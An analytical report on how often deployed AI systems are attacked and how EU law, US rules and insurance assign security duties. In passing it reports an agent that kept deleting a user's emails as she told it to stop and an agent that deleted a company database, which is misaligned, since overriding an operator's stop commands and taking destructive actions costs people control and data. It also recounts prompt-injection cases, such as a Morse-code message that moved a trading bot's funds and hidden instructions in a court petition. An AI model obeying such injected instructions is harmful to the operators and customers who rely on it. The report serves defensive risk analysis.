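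The 2026 survey by Kakkad and colleagues is newer but had only 12 respondents, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Even if none of the 12 had seen an attack, more than 20% of such professionals could still have seen one.

### IBM's figure of one in five

Most press accounts cite a larger and more recent number from IBM's yearly study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of them reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. Alston Privacy gives the exact share as 21%, or about 126 organisations. The share was 13% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

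The 21% is a share of organisations that had a breach, not of all organisations that use AI. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 companies have a breach in a year, and a fifth of those breaches involve AI. Then 10 of the 1,000 companies, or 1%, have had a breach involving AI. The survey also leaves out companies whose models were attacked without causing a breach.

What counts as a case is also unclear. IBM's press release refers to breaches "targeting" AI, whereas Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) refers to incidents "involving" an AI model or application. "Involving" would cover the theft of a chatbot's customer records from a badly configured server, even if the thief never sent the model any input.

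Two other figures from the same study involve AI but do not measure how often it is attacked. One in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, and nearly half of those cases were deepfake impersonations. Employees' use of unapproved AI tools figured in 43% of security incidents, but that figure does not show whether anyone attacked the tools.

Among organisations in the study that had an AI incident, 92% lacked access controls such as multifactor authentication on their AI systems. Across the whole sample, 40% had access controls on their AI models and data, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). If both questions measured the same thing, about 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI incident, compared with about 32% of those without. The real gap is probably smaller, because a company that has just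 had an incident is more likely to call its controls inadequate.

IBM sponsors and analyses the study and advertises its own data-security products beside the results. It benefits from a high number, though the number may still be accurate. The rise from 13% to 21% could mean that attackers had become more interested in AI, that companies had more AI systems to attack, or that companies had become better at noticing attacks.

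### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects media reports of harm involving AI, which members of the public can submit. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, reports rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Very few of the incidents are attacks on AI systems.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group, with 27. Another group of 11 covers agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and even this one mixes three different things:

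- In at least three cases, somebody attacked an AI system. An X user reportedly sent a message in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of well-known Instagram accounts, and a petition to a Brazilian labour court contained hidden instructions for an AI system called Galileu.
- In at least three, criminals allegedly used AI against other targets, for example to run ransomware or build phishing sites.
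- At least three had no attacker. One was an agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's own AI alignment director while she told it to stop.

The three cases are 2% of the 148, but other groups may contain more. For example, a gang in the Indian city of Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the phone number linked to a businessman's national identity record. The database lists this case under scams, but it was also an evasion attack if software checked the face.

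Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of frequency, because they partly depend on what the editors looked for. For example, he searched Kosovo's media for older cases, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. The database added 36% more incidents than in the previous three months, when it added 109. Without those 15, the increase would be 22%, though the earlier batch also included cases from his searches of the Balkan press.

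A broader definition gives a much larger total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds "incidents and hazards" in the news. It listed about 17,629 in September 2026, while the AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July. One of the OECD's entries is a warning from China's minister of state security about threats from AI, which may be a hazard but is not an attack.

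Researchers also disagree about how to classify the same case. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts independently rated ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tracker uses language models to classify incidents at scale, and several models matched the experts' consensus at least as well as the experts had matched each other. That is a low standard, and ten incidents are too few to show firmly that the models meet it.

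### Why the counts are too low

An incident has to pass through several stages before it appears in a database. Suppose attackers fool deployed models 1,000 times in a year. Operators notice 10% of the cases and disclose a fifth of those, and journalists write about half of the ones disclosed. The database gains 10 incidents. If operators notice 20% the next year, it gains 20, and a reader might conclude that attacks had doubled when their number hadn't changed.

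More attacks probably go uncounted at the first stage, detection, than at any later one. Even ordinary breaches took an average of 183 days to identify, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. An intruder on a network may leave malware or a strange login behind, but a forged invoice that fools a model leaves a valid request, a valid answer and a payment the system had permission to make. Unless the operator keeps the input and someone later examines it, the case looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

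Help Net Security reports that attackers themselves disclosed roughly one in six of the breaches in IBM's sample, often presumably to demand money. Someone who has found a way past a fraud model, by contrast, gains nothing by announcing it.

Companies that notice an attack have reasons not to report it, such as the fear of lawsuits or of showing others how to repeat it. Reporting rules don't always cover these attacks, because legislators wrote many of them for breached systems and leaked data. For example, DORA, the EU law for financial firms, may not cover a thief who fools a fraud-detection model. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts because it relies on media reports, and that people discussing "serious" incidents in 2024 had no agreed standard for them.

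### Why the danger can look larger than it is

Security vendors gain customers and researchers gain publications by publicising attacks that work, whereas few people write about attacks that fail.

Zhang (2026) tried to measure this preference in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. He classified the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security as attacks or defences. After removing duplicates, he had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 among papers published in security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 among those at AI venues.

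The ratio of attack to defence citations depends heavily on which reviews are included. Counting duplicates, the appendix shows 787 attack citations and 563 defence citations, or 1.40 to 1. Removing one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, would lower the ratio to 1.10. Removing one on mathematical guarantees, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, would raise it to 1.92. But 12 of the 16 reviews in the appendix cite more attacks than defences, so the choice of reviews probably doesn't explain the preference for attacks.

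Zhang's explanation is more useful than his ratio for judging how often deployed systems are attacked. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. For example, attacks that reconstruct private training examples from a model's training updates are often strongest when each update comes from a single example. Companies also tend to keep their working defences secret, so published research describes many broken models and few protected ones.

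One reply is that researchers need to understand attacks before they can defend against them. Zhang finds this persuasive for new areas but less so for old ones such as evasion, and points out that the gap widened as the field grew. Neither view makes the published attacks false, but 644 attack papers are very little evidence of how many criminals have tried any of the attacks.

### Is AI security a separate problem?

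Many security specialists think that most attacks on AI systems are ordinary cyberattacks on systems that happen to include AI. They say a company should protect its passwords, limit access and install updates before it tries to defend against adversarial examples. Others reply that even after a company takes these steps, its model can still follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

The survey evidence on frequency favours the first group. In IBM's study, the two most common causes of AI incidents were compromised applications, plug-ins or connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). IBM concludes that many of the breaches came from weaknesses in the affected companies' wider systems, not from flaws in a particular model. Of the 15 circumventions that Grosse and colleagues could classify, ten were data breaches or other attacks and five were attacks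 on machine learning. ASIS's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, an account of IBM's 2025 study, calls evasion attacks rare but potentially very damaging.

However, IBM's two leading causes together account for at most 54% of the AI incidents. The most expensive types in the study were prompt injection, at an average of $5.89 million, and model inversion, in which an attacker extracts training data through a model's answers, at $6.07 million. These averages don't show how many organisations reported either type. The categories can also overlap. If an assistant follows instructions in an email and sends out files through a plug-in with too much access, one respondent may blame the email and another the plug-in.

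Individual cases allow a better test, because one can ask what would have stopped each of them:

| Case | How the attacker succeeded or tried to | Would ordinary security have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM packages | A stolen publishing token | Yes, for users who delayed new versions by a few days |
| Test agents that entered Indian organisations | Exposed credentials and excessive permissions | Probably |
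| Sabotaged labels in the 2022 survey | Workers with legitimate access | Only in part, since labelling was their job |
| Morse-code message to the trading bot | A manipulated input | No, but a limit on transfers would have reduced the loss |
| Hidden text in the Brazilian petition | A manipulated input | No, because a court has to accept petitions |
| Phishing pages with blurred images | A manipulated input | No, because the detector has to examine strangers' pages |

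These cases are a selection, so the number in each row doesn't show how common that kind of attack is. They fall into two groups, depending on how the attacker reached the system. When the attacker needed unauthorized access, established security measures work, and operators should spend on those first. Stronger passwords don't help when the system has to accept input from strangers, so the operator has to test the model with manipulated inputs, check its conclusions against another source, or restrict what it can do.

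A cap on transfers is an old security measure, but it can't help when the system provides only the model's judgement. A phishing detector, for example, moves no money, and if it accepts a fake bank page as genuine, the wrong answer alone causes the harm.

The six cybersecurity agencies that issued the May 2026 guidance on AI agents say that AI security belongs within cybersecurity. Much of their advice, such as least privilege, would be familiar to anyone who runs a network. Putting AI security within cybersecurity also settles who is responsible for protecting the model, which practitioners had disagreed about in earlier interviews.

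It works only if the security team understands how models fail. Of the 139 practitioners surveyed in 2022, 82% said they knew machine learning and 34.5% said they knew security, but only 17.3% said they knew both and also knew about attacks on models. A team that doesn't know about such attacks could investigate the trading bot, find that nobody had stolen its credentials, and close the case.

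## How law, standards and insurance made AI security an operator's duty

Many practitioners in the early 2020s thought that protecting a model was someone else's job. A law or contract can name who is responsible, require evidence that they did the work, and make them pay if they didn't. Suppose the company with the invoice agent adds a contract clause requiring the vendor to try 200 forged invoices on each new version, send the company the results, and cover the first $100,000 of any loss if it skips the test. The clause gives someone at the vendor the job of running the test and someone at the company the job of reading the results.

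Some industries already had security duties under rules such as DORA, which covers European financial firms, and the FDA's requirements for makers of new medical devices. Lawmakers, standards bodies and insurers have since added requirements that apply across industries, though most of the binding ones fall more heavily on companies that develop AI than on those that use it.

### What Article 15 covers

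The European Union's AI Act calls an operator such as a bank or hospital a deployer. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

Article 15, the Act's main security rule, applies only to high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and systems built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. National Law Review also lists machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to move machinery under its own industry's rules.

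The Act leaves out many systems that attackers would want to fool. It exempts fraud detection from the high-risk credit category and doesn't cover AI used only for defence or national security. An agent that pays invoices isn't on the high-risk list either. In critical infrastructure, only safety components are high-risk, and the July amendment narrowed that term. A system meant solely to improve efficiency is no longer treated as having a safety function, but a component still qualifies if its failure endangers people or property. A utility and its supplier could reasonably disagree about whether a demand forecasting system qualifies, because its purpose is to save money but a falsified forecast can leave a grid short of power.

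Providers must make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text, which names five problems that a provider's defences must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means corrupting a pre-trained component such as a downloaded model
- evasion, which the text also calls adversarial examples
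- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the article describes evasion as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is probably broad enough to include it. The list is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into another company's systems without an attacker's help. A regulator might instead use the article's separate requirement for resilience to errors and faults, including those that arise when a system interacts with other systems.

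Article 15 is much less clear about how resilient a system must be. Suppose a model that reads scans gives the right answer on 95% of altered images. The article doesn't settle whether 95% is enough, how large the alterations should be, or how many attempts the tester should make. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research, so that standards bodies can write usable tests.

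Deployers have lighter duties, mostly under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. A hospital that buys scan-reading software must therefore watch how the software behaves and keep records that an investigator could use, but it doesn't have to prove that the software resists evasion.

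### Later dates and existing duties

Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026. The July amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products. The European Union says the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, and complying without them would have cost more than expected.

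Even after those dates, older systems have a grace period. A provider that first sells a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting Article 15 until the provider significantly changes its design. This could discourage the provider from redesigning a weak model, since a major repair might trigger all the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

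Developers of general-purpose models, such as the LLMs behind most agents, have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, according to CMS. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend them. Under Article 55, developers of models classed as a systemic risk must carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties do not apply to an operator that rents such a model, though it may benefit from them.

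Operators already have one broad duty. Since February 2025, the Act has required providers and deployers to see to their employees' AI literacy. The amended version requires them only to take measures that support it, not to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Serious training could help, since few practitioners in the 2022 survey knew both machine learning and security, but a short course on using chatbots might also satisfy the rule.

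### Standards, audits and promises

European technical standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. A manufacturer can also use the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. If its declaration under that act covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, its AI system is treated as meeting them. The declaration helps a buyer worried about evasion attacks only if the manufacturer's assessment went beyond ordinary software flaws.

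In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Cyber AI Profile are voluntary, so an operator has to follow either one only if a contract or another rule requires it. The profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, organizes its advice on AI under the headings of NIST's general cybersecurity framework, which many security teams already use.

An Illinois law requires developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year if their revenue exceeded $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar laws without this requirement. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

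*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks. These risks include mass casualties or property damage caused by models that help with weapons, attack autonomously or escape their developer's control. A developer that promises less in its plan will therefore have fewer commitments to show it has met. A hospital also can't tell from such an audit whether its AI assistant will obey an instruction hidden in a referral letter. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that needs an audit, so a bad report would probably cost the developer more in lost customers.

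President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but it creates no legal duty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or test method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different tests.

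| Instrument | Does it bind the developer? | Does it bind the operator? | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, with lighter duties from the same dates | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025 | No | Fines |
| European technical standards | No | No | The provider has to prove compliance another way |
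| NIST's framework and profile | No | No | None, unless a contract sets one |
| Illinois law | Yes, if the developer is large | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | No, though six companies have made promises | No | None in the accord |

### What insurance may pay for

An operator can also have a security duty because its insurer demands one. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. No law had required the company to use multifactor authentication, but it had stated in its insurance application that it did. Travelers said the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

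Most established questions on cyber insurance applications concern ordinary measures like this one, along with backups and software updates. They are relevant to AI too, since most of the organisations with AI incidents in IBM's study lacked access controls on their AI systems. An insurer could also ask whether an AI agent can change bank details, but shared questions about AI may take a while to appear. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* says that even the policies vary considerably in how they treat AI losses.

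Insurers used to cover many of these losses without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology firm's professional cover could pay when its software made errors. Whether a policy pays depends on its exact wording, but an operator might expect disputes like these:

| Loss | Policy that might pay | Possible dispute |
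|---|---|---|
| An emailed instruction makes an assistant leak client records | Cyber | Little, because a data breach normally triggers the cover |
| A forged invoice leads an agent to pay a fraudster | Crime, or cyber cover for fraudulent transfers | Whether fooling the agent counts as fooling the company |
| A company's own agent deletes its database | Cyber | Whether there was a security breach if nobody broke in |
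| A chatbot's bad advice leads a customer to flood his house | General liability | Whether the policy has one of the new AI exclusions |

The 2026 cyber cover that the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund provides to lawyers shows why the third case is difficult. Its liability section pays for claims that follow a "Data Breach" or a "Security Breach", or a failure to disclose one in time. PocketOS lost its database to an agent that used valid permissions, and that loss may not count as either kind of breach. The cyber insurer Coalition (2024) added wording for an "AI security event", in which AI causes a computer system's security to fail. That wording would help if an attacker's AI broke into the network, but it may not help if a fraudster misleads a model while every security measure works.

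An operator's AI insurance may also cover less than the operator expects. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The company whose model paid invoices on its own and faced ten times the attempts had an expected loss of $3 million a year, so such a policy would leave it with at least $2.5 million of that loss. The article adds that some insurers exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once, which is a danger when many operators share one supplier.

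### What the new exclusions remove

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies pay when a business harms someone else, not when money is stolen from the business itself. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the narrowest of the three, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, when it arises out of generative AI. A second form also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big I, an association of insurance agents. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

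The ISO defines generative AI as a trained system able to create "content or responses", which clearly includes a chatbot. An insurer might also argue that a predictive model's decision to block a payment is a response, although the policyholder could reply that nobody calls such a model generative. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, which covers "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Under that wording, a business could lose cover because its supplier used AI.

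According to an analysis cited in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, state regulators had approved more than 41% of the insurers' filings and rejected less than 1%. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it was still unclear in July 2026 how many policies would contain the exclusions. An exclusion gives an operator a reason to be careful, because the operator has to bear the loss, but it also removes the insurer's reason to check the operator's security.

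New insurers are offering to cover the losses that others exclude. One of them, Testudo, promised cover for generative AI without lengthy audits, according to Big I. Avoiding lengthy audits makes the policy easier for a small business to buy, but it also gives the business less reason to fix anything.

### Do duties make systems safer?

The economic argument for giving providers a duty is that they can make some repairs far more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose 100 companies use the same invoice model, and each expects to lose $300,000 a year to its errors. The provider could halve the error rate for $200,000, which would save each customer $150,000 a year, or $15 million in total. No single customer would pay for the repair, because it would cost more than that customer would save in a year. If the provider had to bear even a tenth of the losses, it would make the repair.

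Operators need a duty as well, because the vendor can't take every precaution. Only the operator can decide to keep the clerk, whose checks cut the loss from $300,000 to $10,000. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, the operator might dismiss her.

Older cybersecurity rules give some evidence that legal duties work. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that American state laws requiring companies to tell customers about breaches reduced the resulting identity theft by about 6%. That benefit is modest, but the rule is fairly cheap to comply with. A similar rule for attacks on models might achieve less, because a company can't report an attack that it has mistaken for an ordinary error.

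A company can also pass an audit and still be insecure. The American retailer Target was certified under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen some 40 million card numbers from it. Audits of AI models could be even less reliable, because researchers have often broken defences that passed earlier tests, and an auditor who only repeated those tests might approve the same defences.

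Small operators get less benefit from the same security spending. Suppose an audit costs $40,000 a year and leads to changes that halve the expected loss. It saves $150,000 at the company whose model makes payments on its own, but only $5,000 at the company with the clerk, where the audit costs more than the entire expected loss of $10,000. The EU has reduced the burden on smaller providers, for example by letting all small and medium-sized ones use a simplified quality system. It also applies the lower of the two limits on fines to somewhat larger firms, so one with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules instead of €15 million. But a small firm's model is as easy to fool as a large firm's, and its customers may lose just as much.

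Audits are more useful when their results don't depend on the tester's skill. For example, an audit can check whether an invoice agent has permission to change bank details, or whether the company can still pay its suppliers with the agent switched off. A small operator could do both checks itself with a few days' work.
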